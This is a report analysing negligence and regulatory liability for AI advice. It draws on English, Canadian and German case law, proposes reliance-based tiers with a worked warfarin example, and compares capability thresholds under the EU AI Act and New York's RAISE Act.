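A careless adviser is not liable for every loss that follows from the advice. Lawyers call this limit the scope of the duty. Lord Hoffmann gave the standard illustration in *South Australia Asset Management Corporation v York Montague* (1997), known as *SAAMCO*. A mountaineer asks a doctor about his knee, and the doctor carelessly says it is fit. The mountaineer goes on an expedition he would otherwise have cancelled and suffers an ordinary climbing injury unrelated to the knee. The doctor is not liable for the injury, because the examination was meant to protect the mountaineer only against the risk of a bad knee.

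*SAAMCO* concerned valuers who had overvalued property before the market fell. Suppose a lender advances £8 million on a building that a valuer says is worth £10 million but is really worth £6 million. Prices then fall, the borrower defaults, and the building sells for £3 million. The lender has lost £5 million and would never have made the loan if it had known the true value, but it can recover only £4 million, the amount of the overvaluation. If the building had really been worth £10 million, the same £3 million fall in prices would still have cost the lender £1 million.

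The limit can defeat a claim entirely. Gabriel lost nearly all of the £200,000 he lent and was only partly at fault, but the UK Supreme Court awarded him nothing. The solicitor had not undertaken to protect him from a bad investment, and Gabriel would have lost the money even if the builder had spent all of it on the development, because converting the tower would have cost far more than the loan.

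In *Khan v Meadows* (2021), the UK Supreme Court applied the same principle to medical advice. Ms Meadows's son had haemophilia and unrelated autism. If she had known she carried the haemophilia gene, she would have had the foetus tested and ended the pregnancy, so Dr Khan's mistake was a cause of the costs of both conditions. The two sides agreed that these costs were £1.4 million for haemophilia and £7.6 million for autism, according to Hailsham Chambers. The court awarded only the £1.4 million because Ms Meadows had gone to the practice about one specific risk, and even if the advice had been true, her child could still have had autism.

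The same reasoning would limit claims over AI advice. If a tax assistant wrongly tells a user that an investment qualifies for tax relief, the provider might have to compensate the user for the lost relief, but not normally for the loss if the investment itself collapses. Wong suggests that marketing a chatbot as an "intelligent assistant" may mean its purpose is to provide a service comparable to a human secretary's. This argument would help a user whose assistant recorded the wrong filing deadline, but it would be less useful to the Swiss patient, since few people expect a secretary to assess double vision. He would do better to cite anything the company had said about using the product for health questions.

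### The six questions, with one case worked through

The seven judges who decided *Khan* also decided *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton UK LLP* (2021) on the same day. The society was a small lender that specialised in lifetime mortgages, which are fixed-rate loans to older homeowners. The borrower repays nothing until they die, move out or choose to end the loan. The society funded these loans by borrowing at variable rates, so it would lose money if rates rose too far. To protect itself, it bought interest rate swaps, contracts under which it paid a bank a fixed rate and received a variable one.

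The market value of the swaps moved whenever expected interest rates changed, and since 2005 the society had been required to show that value in its accounts. Large swings would have forced it to hold more capital to satisfy the regulator. Hedge accounting would have solved this by letting the society adjust the stated value of the mortgages in the opposite direction. In April 2006 its auditors, Grant Thornton, advised that it could use this method. The advice was wrong, partly because many of the swaps ran for 50 years and the mortgages would end much sooner.

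The auditors repeated the advice every year until March 2013, when they told the society about the mistake. Interest rates had fallen sharply after the 2008 financial crisis, and the swaps had become a heavy liability that did not show in the accounts. A reported capital surplus of £20.4 million for 2011 turned into a deficit of £17.9 million. The society had to end all its swaps early, at a cost of £32.7 million.

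Lord Hodge and Lord Sales, who wrote the main judgment in both cases, set out six questions for analysing a negligence claim. The table applies them to the society's claim.

| Question | Answer for the society |
|---|---|
| 1. Can a claimant sue in negligence for this kind of harm? | Yes. The claim was for financial loss caused by professional advice. |
| 2. Which risks did the duty cover? | The risk that the society would not have enough capital to hold the swaps. |
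| 3. Did the defendant breach the duty? | Yes. Grant Thornton admitted negligence in its audits, and the trial judge found that the 2006 advice was negligent too. |
| 4. Did the breach in fact cause the loss? | Yes. With correct advice, the society would have closed its existing swaps in 2006 and bought no more long-term ones. |
| 5. Is the loss closely enough connected with the subject of the duty? | Yes. The society had to end the swaps because, without hedge accounting, it was short of capital. |
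| 6. Is there another reason to refuse compensation, such as a loss too remote from the breach or one the claimant should have avoided? | No. The loss was foreseeable and the advice was an effective cause of it. |

The society had also made £5.96 million from the mortgages it took on because of the advice, which reduced its net loss to about £26.7 million. The trial judge had found the society equally to blame, because it had taken an imprudent risk by buying 50-year swaps and its own finance director had wrongly thought that hedge accounting was available. The damages were therefore half the net loss, about £13.4 million.

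The lower courts had refused to award damages for the main loss. The trial judge attributed it to market forces for which the auditors had not taken responsibility. The Court of Appeal classified the auditors' work as information and not advice, using Lord Hoffmann's distinction in *SAAMCO*. An adviser in his sense guides the whole decision and is responsible for all its foreseeable consequences, whereas someone who only supplies information is responsible for the consequences of that information being wrong. The UK Supreme Court thought this distinction too rigid and started instead with the purpose for which the auditors had given their opinion. Although they had not advised on whether the swaps were a good deal, they knew that the society could afford them only with hedge accounting.

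Lord Burrows found the six questions unnecessary and proposed seven more conventional ones, while Lord Leggatt preferred to treat the issue as one of causation, though both agreed on the result. Their disagreement matters less for AI than the difficulty of separating information from advice. A regulator who sorted assistants into those that inform and those that advise would face the same borderline cases as the Court of Appeal, and might do better to look at what users need the answer for.

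### Starting to help

People generally have no legal duty to help a stranger, but they can acquire one by starting. Under section 323 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, the rule covers anyone who undertakes a service that they should recognise as necessary to protect another person or that person's property. The Kansas court in *Cunningham v. Braum's Ice Cream & Dairy Store* noted that it applies whether or not the helper receives payment. The helper has to take reasonable care, and is liable for physical harm if either:

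- their carelessness increased the risk of that harm; or
- the harm resulted from the other person's reliance on the help.

In *Defensive AI*, Gringras illustrates the idea with two New York cases. In *Zelenko v. Gimbel Bros.* (1935), a woman fell ill in a department store, and staff moved her to the store's infirmary, where she died six hours later. The store had no duty to treat her, but by taking her out of sight, it had kept her from passers-by who might have called an ambulance. In *Florence v. Goldberg* (1978), the police had regularly guarded a school crossing, and parents had come to depend on it. A car hit a child on a day when no guard came, and the court held the city liable.

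*Zelenko* shows why reliance is not always necessary. The woman may not have relied on the store, but its intervention left her worse off. Gringras thinks the same can happen with health chatbots. A worried person who gets no answer still has a reason to see a doctor, but a reassuring answer may lead them to stay at home. He also argues that withholding medical information can be negligent.

The rule covers only physical harm, so it would not help somebody who lost money on bad investment advice. In *DeJesus v. Liberty Mutual Insurance* (1966), a Pennsylvania court held that a claim against an insurer failed under section 323 even if the insurer had undertaken to develop safety techniques. Helpers are also liable only for the help they chose to give, and Gringras cites the Illinois case *Bell v. Hutsell* (2011) for this point. An assistant that explains how to read a blood-pressure monitor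 has not undertaken to diagnose the user's headache. If it goes on to assess the headache, its provider will find it much harder to deny undertaking that assessment.

### Loyalty as well as care

Some advisers owe fiduciary duties, which require loyalty as well as care. A fiduciary has undertaken to act for another person in circumstances of trust and confidence, and has to put that person's interests first. Solicitors are fiduciaries for their clients, as trustees are for the people whose money they hold. Fiduciaries must not make a secret profit from the relationship, and if they do, they may have to hand it over even if the client has lost nothing.

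Carelessness alone does not breach these duties. In *Bristol and West Building Society v Mothew* (1996), a solicitor wrongly told a lender that some house buyers were not borrowing from anybody else. The Court of Appeal held that he had been careless but not disloyal, because he had made an honest mistake.

Most people who give advice are not fiduciaries, because they have never agreed to set aside their own interests. In *Hopcraft v Close Brothers* (2025), the UK Supreme Court held that car dealers who arranged loans for their customers and took commission from the lenders owed the customers no duty of loyalty. The customers may well have trusted the dealers to find a reasonable loan, but the dealers were plainly trying to sell cars at a profit.

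An AI company would probably be in a similar position, however much its users trust the assistant. Suppose an assistant recommends a decent savings account because the bank pays for recommendations, when a rival account pays more interest. The recommendation might satisfy a duty of care, but a fiduciary would also have to disclose the payment and get the user's consent. Lawmakers who want assistants to be loyal as well as competent would have to require loyalty separately, because users' reasonable reliance would not be enough to create that duty.

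### When the claimant was also careless

Before 1945, claimants in England who were partly to blame for their own harm usually recovered nothing. The Law Reform (Contributory Negligence) Act 1945 lets judges reduce the damages by whatever share they think just. Judges consider how blameworthy each side was and how much each side's conduct contributed to the harm.

A claimant can be entitled to rely on advice and still be careless in acting on it. Manchester Building Society could reasonably trust its auditors on an accounting rule, but nobody had advised it to buy swaps that would outlast its mortgages by decades. In *Hughes-Holland*, the Court of Appeal would have reduced any damages by 75%, because Gabriel was an experienced businessman who had misjudged the project himself.

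The award can also depend on whether a court applies the reduction before or after the *SAAMCO* limit. In *Platform Home Loans v Oyston Shipways*, reported by Estates Gazette, a lender lost £611,748 after a valuer overvalued a property by £500,000. The lender was 20% to blame. A lower court took the 20% off the £500,000 and awarded £400,000. The House of Lords took it off the whole loss, which left £489,398. Because this was below the £500,000 limit, the lender received all of it.

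A judge has much less room for compromise when deciding whether reliance was reasonable. In *Steel*, the bank's reliance was unreasonable, so the solicitor owed it no duty and there were no damages to divide. Suppose the Swiss patient's permanent injury were valued at £600,000. If his claim depended on his reliance on the chatbot and the judge found that reliance unreasonable, he would receive nothing. If the judge found it reasonable but thought the patient 40% to blame for ignoring the specialist's instruction, he would receive £360,000.

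Most American states reduce damages in proportion to the claimant's fault, but many of those refuse any compensation once the claimant's share reaches or passes half. A few still bar the claim if the claimant was at fault at all.

A regulator placing a product in a tier before release cannot adjust for each user's conduct. If many users will predictably ignore a warning to see a doctor, the regulator has a reason to require a safer design, even if a court would later reduce the damages awarded to each person who ignored the warning.

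## The case for tiering AI advice by reliance

A wrong answer about a medicine causes injury only when somebody acts on it, for example by taking the wrong dose. Suppose a medical encyclopaedia and a pharmacy offer chatbots that run on the same model, and each chatbot gives 100 dangerous answers a month. If 5% of the encyclopaedia's readers and 60% of the pharmacy's customers act on such an answer without checking it, the encyclopaedia's chatbot endangers about five people a month and the pharmacy's about 60. Both chatbots would get the same score on a test of the model, so a regulator would have to look at how people use them to see which is more dangerous.

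Providers have considerable influence over that difference. *Caveat Lector* (2024), an article on language models in legal practice, points out that people may trust a firm's own chatbot more than one from Microsoft, even if both use the same model. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, describe answers that are plausible, helpful and confident but contain mistakes, so the tone does little to help users tell good answers from bad ones. Providers can change the tone, and they also decide whether an answer links to its sources or ends in a recommendation, and what the advertisements promise. If obligations depended on reliance, a company could either make its product easier to check or accept the heavier duties.

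Lawmakers would also borrow a concept, reliance, that courts have used for a century and that some statutes on medical software and financial advice already use as a dividing line.

### The Air Canada case

The decision that applies these rules most directly to a chatbot concerns a small claim over air fares. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that excluded claims made after travel.

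Moffatt paid CA$794.98 for the flight out and CA$845.38 for the flight back, and applied for the reduction on 17 November. In February an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The airline offered a CA$200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided the claim for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes. Moffatt had to prove five things, and succeeded on all of them:

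- **Duty of care.** Air Canada owed a duty because it was supplying a service to a consumer.
- **A false or misleading statement.** The chatbot's answer contradicted the airline's actual policy.
- **Carelessness.** The airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate.
- **Reasonable reliance.** Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the website was right and another wrong.
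- **Resulting loss.** Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare.

Rivers awarded $650.88, the difference between what he took Moffatt to have paid and the price with bereavement fares. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to $812.02.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. The airline's better argument was that the correct policy was one click away. In *Steel v NRAM*, a bank lost because it could easily have checked a solicitor's email against its own file. But Moffatt had only two statements from the same company and no independent record, and Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one statement against the other. Pinsent Masons' *Air Canada chatbot case highlights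 AI liability risks* adds that the tribunal clearly considered the airline better placed than a customer to make the chatbot accurate.

The decision only weakly supports a system of tiers. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked, so Rivers did not have to consider what careful testing would have involved. The airline also relied on its standard terms without producing them, so the decision leaves open whether a well-drafted term would have protected it. In an email discussion among private-law scholars, Hoyle (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, thought the result must be right, because a chatbot that gives wrong information is no different from a web page that does. Steve Hedley, who started the discussion, called it a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis.

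A German court has since held a business responsible for its chatbot without requiring proof of reliance. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes a consumer organisation's claim against two doctors whose company's chatbot allegedly called them specialists in aesthetic medicine. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party and prohibited the false claims under unfair competition law. It allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. DLA Piper think the German and Canadian decisions may point towards something close to strict liability (liability without proof of carelessness) for chatbot statements on companies' own websites. If courts go that far, a deployer's liability will depend mainly on whose chatbot it was, and less on whether the customer's reliance was reasonable.

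### What providers know and what they promise

Rivers based Air Canada's duty on its commercial relationship with Moffatt, so he did not need to ask whether anyone at the airline knew about Moffatt's question. That issue is harder to avoid when a duty depends on the adviser knowing what the listener wants the advice for. Wills wants to close this gap by redefining knowledge so that a company could not defend itself by saying that none of its employees had read the user's message.

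Wills also considers who controls such a system, and would give more weight to who understands how it works than to whose hardware it runs on. Running a developer's model on its own server would not by itself make a clinic responsible for everything the model did. This helps divide duties between developers and deployers, though often neither will understand the whole system, since the developer knows the model and the clinic knows its patients.

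Wills also raises the problem of how to treat somebody who follows a careless process but reaches a defensible result. Suppose a surveyor asks an untested chatbot to value a house, and the figure falls within the range a competent valuer might have given. A court could say that the surveyor was careless but caused no loss, or that there was no breach. Rules that apply before a chatbot is released avoid this problem, because a regulator can require testing regardless of whether a particular answer turns out to be defensible.

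Wong argues that the kinds of loss a chatbot provider should be liable for depend heavily on what it has told users the product can do, and on the purpose of those statements. On this basis, he compares an "intelligent assistant" with a human secretary. He thinks liability should reflect the risk the provider implicitly accepted by agreeing to supply the service. Where chatbots replace employees, he adds, contracts will probably govern the relationship, but a duty of care in negligence can exist alongside a contract.

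Marketing is useful for tiering because regulators can read it on the day a product launches, before anyone is hurt. But "intelligent assistant" is a vague description, and a company could advertise modestly and still design a product that people trust completely. Regulators would therefore have to base a reliance tier on the product's behaviour as well as its advertising.

### Whose statement is it?

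The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement is the fullest English analysis of the problem. A claim for negligent misstatement requires a statement by a legal person, or by somebody or something on that person's behalf. An AI system is not a legal person, and Enyo Law report that no English authority settles whether it can make a statement on a legal person's behalf.

A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that the Taskforce thinks a court will probably treat a chatbot's statements as a business's own if the business presents the chatbot as communicating with its authority. But the Taskforce thinks a court is unlikely to regard the developer of a general-purpose model, or of a particular application, as "making a statement" to the chatbot's users. A provider is also less likely to be treated as making the statement if it labels output as AI-generated and says it does not review that output.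 The provider may still make implied promises about how it developed and tested the tool, or about the tool's accuracy.

This considerably narrows the case for tiering by reliance. Existing law fits an airline's customer-service chatbot well, but not the Swiss patient's conversation with ChatGPT, because OpenAI had built the system and no hospital or other business was presenting the answer as its own. Even if his reliance was entirely reasonable, a claim for misstatement could fail because no legal person had made the statement.

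A user in his position might instead claim that the developer was careless in building or testing the product. The Taskforce thinks such a claim is more promising against the developer of a specialised tool. A&O Shearman describe the Taskforce's example of software that helps radiologists read scans. The developer may owe a duty if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely, would be hard for radiologists to detect, and would cause harm. This is close to a reliance test because it depends partly on whether the user can check the output.

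For general-purpose models, the Taskforce thinks a duty is unlikely where the harm comes from an unforeseeable or insufficiently tested use. Tom Whittaker, a member of the expert group that supported the drafting, describes the position of these developers as nuanced. Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, says that it depends on whether the particular use was foreseeable. That qualification seems important. A developer might not foresee that a factory will use its model to control a furnace, but with about a third of US adults using chatbots for health purposes, it can hardly be surprised by a question about double vision. (As Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) notes, the Taskforce is readier to see developers as liable when AI systems act autonomously.)

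Application developers may have the most to worry about. A&O Shearman describe them as a "squeezed middle", who may be liable to customers but unable to recover the money from the company that supplied the model. The Taskforce thinks a developer that sends out safety updates may be more likely to have assumed a duty of care. A&O Shearman point out that this could discourage updates, although they think the risk of liability for failing to send them will probably outweigh that effect.

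So the courts' experience helps more with judging reliance than with deciding who should be held responsible for it. If lawmakers want reliance tiers to cover the assistants that most people use directly, they will probably have to say so in legislation.

### Four tiers and their duties

The ladder in the following table is this report's own, and no court or regulator uses it. It is based on the seven considerations that recur in the cases, and its duties are adapted from those of human advisers. Each tier includes the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

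| Tier | What places a use there | Duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General information | The answer would be the same for anyone who asked, and the provider claims no special skill. | Describe the product honestly. Correct errors once they come to light. |
| 2. Information applied to the user's facts, which the provider expects the user to check | The user has described their situation and purpose, and can realistically check the answer. | Ask for missing facts that could change the answer. Explain what to check, and where. |
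| 3. Advice the provider invites the user to act on unchecked | The provider professes skill or promises an answer that is ready to use. | Match a competent human adviser in that role. Test the specific task before release. Keep records, warn affected users about serious errors, and carry insurance. |
| 4. Advice to someone who depends on it and cannot check it | The user lacks the knowledge, time, money or alternatives to check, and a mistake would be serious. | Pass the user to a human or an emergency service when necessary. Arrange independent testing with users of this kind, and monitor for harm. |

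Personalisation and knowledge of the user's purpose separate tier 2 from tier 1. The main factors that move a use into tier 3 are professed skill and the lack of any warning specific enough to change what users do. Whether a use belongs in tier 4 depends on how hard the advice is to check, how large the gap in knowledge is between user and adviser, and how much is at stake. If the advice is easy to check, that can outweigh every other factor, as it did in *Steel*.

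A user can reach tier 4 even if the provider did not invite the reliance. Someone who cannot afford a lawyer may depend entirely on a chatbot that its provider advertises for writing emails. The heaviest duties should apply only where the provider knows of the dependence, or could reasonably recognise it from the conversation or from how people generally use the product. It would be unfair to impose them for dependence that the provider could not have noticed.

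Duties should fall on whichever company can perform them. The deployer should answer for inviting users to rely on the advice and for passing them to a human. The developer should test for flaws that only it can find, and tell deployers about them. A company that offers its own model directly to the public would have both sets of duties.

### One conversation in all four tiers

Suppose a customer asks a pharmacy chain's AI assistant what warfarin does, and the assistant explains that the drug makes blood clot more slowly. Anyone could have received this answer, so it belongs in tier 1.

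She then says she takes warfarin herself and asks whether she can have ibuprofen for a sore knee. The question is now in tier 2. Taking the two together raises the risk of bleeding, so the assistant should warn her, ask what other medicines she takes, and tell her to speak to a pharmacist before choosing a painkiller. The pharmacy is open until ten, so she can call to check.

Next she mentions that she forgot yesterday's tablet. The chain advertises a missed-dose service and promises that customers need not wait for a pharmacist. The assistant tells her to skip the missed tablet, take the next one at the usual time, and never take a double dose. This advice is tier 3 because the company has invited her to act on it at once. The company should have tested the service on many versions of this question and should have to meet the standard of a competent pharmacist.

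Shortly after midnight, she returns to the same conversation. She has fallen and hit her head but feels fine. She lives alone and says she will do whatever the assistant thinks best. Someone taking warfarin can bleed inside the skull before feeling ill, and she cannot check for this at home. She is now in tier 4, where the assistant's most important duty is to stop her depending on it. It should tell her to go to an emergency department immediately, help her call an ambulance if she cannot get there safely, and avoid any reassurance that might keep her at home.

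The model and the user stayed the same throughout. A single label for the whole product would either impose emergency safeguards on a dictionary-style answer or leave her without them when she fell. Duties that arise during a conversation, such as asking, warning and referring, therefore have to depend on the question. Testing and insurance have to be in place beforehand, so they should match the highest tier that the provider invites or should expect a substantial number of users to reach. For a general-purpose assistant with hundreds of millions of users, that will often be tier 4, at least for health questions. The tiers would do little to distinguish such assistants from one another, but they would still identify the subjects on which each needs the most care.

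### Judging reliance before anyone has relied

A court considers what one person knew and did, whereas a regulator would have to classify a product that perhaps nobody has used yet. In *Who pays when AI gets it wrong?*, Morgan (2026) similarly argues that the adaptability of English law in general does not provide legal certainty.

But a regulator does not have to predict every user's circumstances. In *Smith v Eric S Bush*, it mattered that most buyers of modest houses did not commission their own survey, and somebody could have established that beforehand with a questionnaire. An AI company could likewise run a trial in which volunteers make realistic but simulated decisions using an assistant that gives some deliberately wrong answers, and count how many check its answers. A rule might place a use in tier 3 if more than a third of the volunteers act on the wrong answers. The threshold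 would be somewhat arbitrary, as speed limits are, but the company could find out in advance whether its product exceeded it. The regulator could then revise the classification using evidence from real use.

Waiting for the courts is also a poor alternative. Whittaker notes that very few AI liability cases have reached them. Tech Policy Press' *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection from Chatbot Harms* describes the Ada Lovelace Institute's finding that existing UK regulation does not effectively manage the risks from AI assistants.

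### Disclaiming a way down the ladder

If inviting people to rely on AI advice brings heavier duties, companies have a reason to disclaim that reliance in small print. The Taskforce's analysis already somewhat encourages this, and A&O Shearman conclude from it that deployers should disclose that a chatbot's output is AI-generated and may be inaccurate.

A general disclaimer probably does little to change what users do. *Caveat Lector* doubts that a line under ChatGPT's answers telling users that ChatGPT can make mistakes is enough to address the risk of over-reliance. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) expects many users to dismiss such notices as boilerplate, and notes that even lawyers who had seen the warnings relied on ChatGPT and were sanctioned by courts.

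Warnings can work when they are specific. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* discusses an American case that OpenAI won after ChatGPT gave a journalist a false account of a lawsuit. ChatGPT had warned him that it could not open the document he had linked to, and that the lawsuit was more recent than its training data. He also knew that ChatGPT sometimes invented things, had the real document, and worked out within about 90 minutes that the account was false. The general warning in OpenAI's terms of use was only one of the facts the court considered.

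A regulator could therefore judge a disclaimer by its effect rather than its wording. A warning would move a product to a lower tier only if it led most users in a trial to check the answer. In tier 4, even a clear instruction to check does not help, because users have no means of checking. A company can still avoid the duties by making the assistant decline certain questions, which would be sensible for some products. But some people who would have received a good answer would then get none, because they have nobody else to ask.

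### Whether the standard is circular

People can reasonably trust a pharmacist partly because the law requires pharmacists to train and register. Trusting AI answers would likewise become more reasonable if a law made providers responsible for them, and would seem foolish if a law declared that users rely on chatbots at their own risk. A critic could say that lawmakers therefore cannot use reasonable reliance to decide which rule to adopt, because what counts as reasonable depends on the rule they have already adopted.

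This is partly true, but much of the standard rests on facts that do not depend on liability law. The bank in *Steel* had the loan terms in its own file regardless of the law on solicitors. A second survey would have cost Mrs Smith money under any rule. How easy an AI answer is to check and how a mistake would affect the person who acts on it do not depend on liability law either. Lawmakers can start from these facts and expect trust to grow if the duties work, as it does with pharmacists.

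The more awkward consequence is that improving an assistant could push it into a higher tier, as its answers become more reasonable to follow unchecked. This makes some sense, even though it seems to penalize good work, because users who have stopped checking will no longer catch the mistakes that remain. Suppose an assistant's error rate falls from 5% to 1%, while the share of users who act without checking rises from 10% to 80%. The share of conversations in which a user acts on a wrong answer then rises from 0.5% to 0.8%. A more accurate product should also pass the tier 3 tests more easily. Even so, regulators would have to keep the extra duties modest enough that companies do not prefer to offer a mediocre assistant that users do not trust enough to follow unchecked.

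### Users who trust too easily

A reasonable reliance standard gives the least protection to people with poor judgment. Someone who believes everything a chatbot writes may need more help than a cautious user, yet a court could find their reliance unreasonable and award them nothing.

Contributory negligence rules soften this a little, but tiers would do more because the duties they impose apply to the product. If a company has to build an assistant that recognises signs of a stroke and tells people to go to hospital, credulous and cautious users benefit equally, without having to prove anything in court.

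This reply fails for a product that sensible people ignore and credulous people follow. If a novelty fortune-telling app started giving advice about tumours, few reasonable people would act on it. A strict reasonable-reliance test would therefore leave the app in tier 1, even if the company's own records showed that hundreds of users had stopped treatment. To catch such a case, the regulator would have to set tiers by the reliance a provider can foresee, and leave courts to consider reasonableness when they decide who receives compensation.

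Tiering by how much people actually rely on advice seems the better rule, and a trial of users could measure it. But it weakens one of the main arguments for tiering by reliance, which is that judges have long experience of deciding whether people were entitled to trust what they were told. Judges have much less experience of predicting how many people will trust it anyway. Regulators would need evidence about users' behaviour that no court has had to collect, and much of it would have to come from the companies they regulate.

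## The case for tiering by model capability

Regulators who sort AI systems by capability do not need evidence about users' behaviour. They can examine the model before release, or ask how much computing power went into training it. The European Union, California and New York have laws that single out the most advanced models in this way, and the leading AI companies use capability thresholds in their safety policies.

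### Compute thresholds and safety frameworks

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on providers whose models are at least as capable as the most advanced ones. Because capabilities are hard to rank, the Act uses training compute as a stand-in. It presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as multiplying two numbers). The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can add models below the threshold. Providers of models in this class must test them, reduce any large-scale risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

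These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers for breaches since August 2026. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but according to Your AI Reference's *EU AI Act omnibus political agreement*, the deal behind the amendments did not change the core duties on general-purpose models.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025. Amendments she signed in March 2026 align it with a California law already in force, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The act covers "frontier models", which IRMI defines as those trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. The heaviest duties fall on large developers, for which the revenue threshold is $500 million, according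 to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing their models' risks, as Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* describes. State thresholds may not last, because a presidential order of December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, as DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) discusses.

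Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* points out that most state AI laws address issues such as discrimination or consumer deception, whereas New York's is about catastrophes. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. If an assistant gave a thousand people dangerous advice about blood thinners in separate conversations, the harm would probably not meet that definition.

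The companies' own frameworks have a similar focus. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for a model's ability to help with biological and chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and speed up AI research. Google DeepMind has a comparable list of "critical capability levels". In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter security and filtering because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make biological or chemical weapons. Companies can rewrite these policies when they like, although the state laws require large developers to follow the version they have published.

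### The European rules that sort by use

The AI Act also has a separate class of "high-risk" systems, based on their purpose. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the fields this class covers. A simple program that ranks job applicants can therefore be high-risk even if its training took far fewer than 10^25 operations. A company that builds such a program on a leading model may have to meet the duties for high-risk systems, while the model's developer meets the duties for advanced models.

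These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the July amendments postponed them. They will now apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, the new date is 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records a vote of 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, and says the delay allows time for the necessary standards to be ready. The compute threshold needed no such delay, which is some evidence that capability lines are easier to put into practice.

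Classification by use depends on the provider's "intended purpose". The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines this as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, technical documents, and promotional or sales materials. Marketing also matters under the reliance line. But the Act's list of uses does not distinguish between answers people check and answers they follow without checking. A company that never mentions a listed use in its materials also has a good argument that its assistant falls outside the class, even if many people use it for that purpose.

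### Dangers that need nobody's trust

If someone uses a model's instructions to make a pathogen and releases it, the people who fall ill have not relied on anything the model produced. The attacker has, but no sensible law would protect that reliance, and everybody else would be safer if the instructions were wrong. The same is true when a criminal uses a model's help to attack a hospital's computers. In these cases the danger comes from the model's competence, so a regulator has to find out whether the model can help an unskilled person get past the difficult steps.

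Negligence law is not much help with such attacks either. Freshfields report that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce compares AI developers with a knife manufacturer, which knows that some customers may misuse its knives but is not generally liable when a criminal stabs someone. A developer might be liable if its system was obviously dangerous and had no suitable safeguards, but the more general the system's purpose, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be. Lawmakers who want developers to guard against this kind of misuse will have to impose the duty in advance.

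Tiering by capability also has practical advantages. A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts and test the model for dangerous skills before release. Checking early matters most when the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), because nobody can recall the copies afterwards. A company cannot lower a model's capability by adding a disclaimer, as it might try to do with reliance. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, so a regulator has few firms to supervise. A repair to one model also reaches every business that uses it.

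Compute is a crude proxy for capability, though. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less training, and they can use the answers of a large model to train a small one with little compute. A fixed threshold will therefore miss some capable models, so it needs to be revised regularly or supplemented with tests of the capabilities themselves.

Capability relates to harm differently in advice, where the main danger is a wrong answer and a better model should give fewer of them. A capability tier would put the heaviest duties on the assistants least likely to be mistaken, and none on an obsolete model that a clinic uses on its website to save money. Supporters could reply that people ask the best models harder questions and trust them with more. They could also argue that if capability makes advice safer, regulators should require a minimum level of it. This second argument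 depends on whether people with a better model make better decisions.

### The Oxford experiment

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues compared what language models could do alone with what people achieved by using them. They released the results in April 2025, and *Nature Medicine* published them in 2026. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student suddenly getting a severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the best response to each, on a five-step scale from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

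Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK imagined themselves in one or two of these situations, chose a response and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search. They collected 600 responses from each group.

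When given the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the best response 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the best response less than 44.2% of the time. The control group did about as well at choosing a response and better at naming a condition, where its odds of success were 1.76 times as high. So on these tasks the models gave people no measurable advantage over a search engine.

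The transcripts show that information was lost at two points. A relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model, partly because users left things out. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the user added symptoms later in only seven of those 16. When a relevant condition did come up, the user's final answer included no relevant condition about half the time. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions that users finally listed, 39% were correct, so users were only slightly better than chance at picking out the right suggestions.

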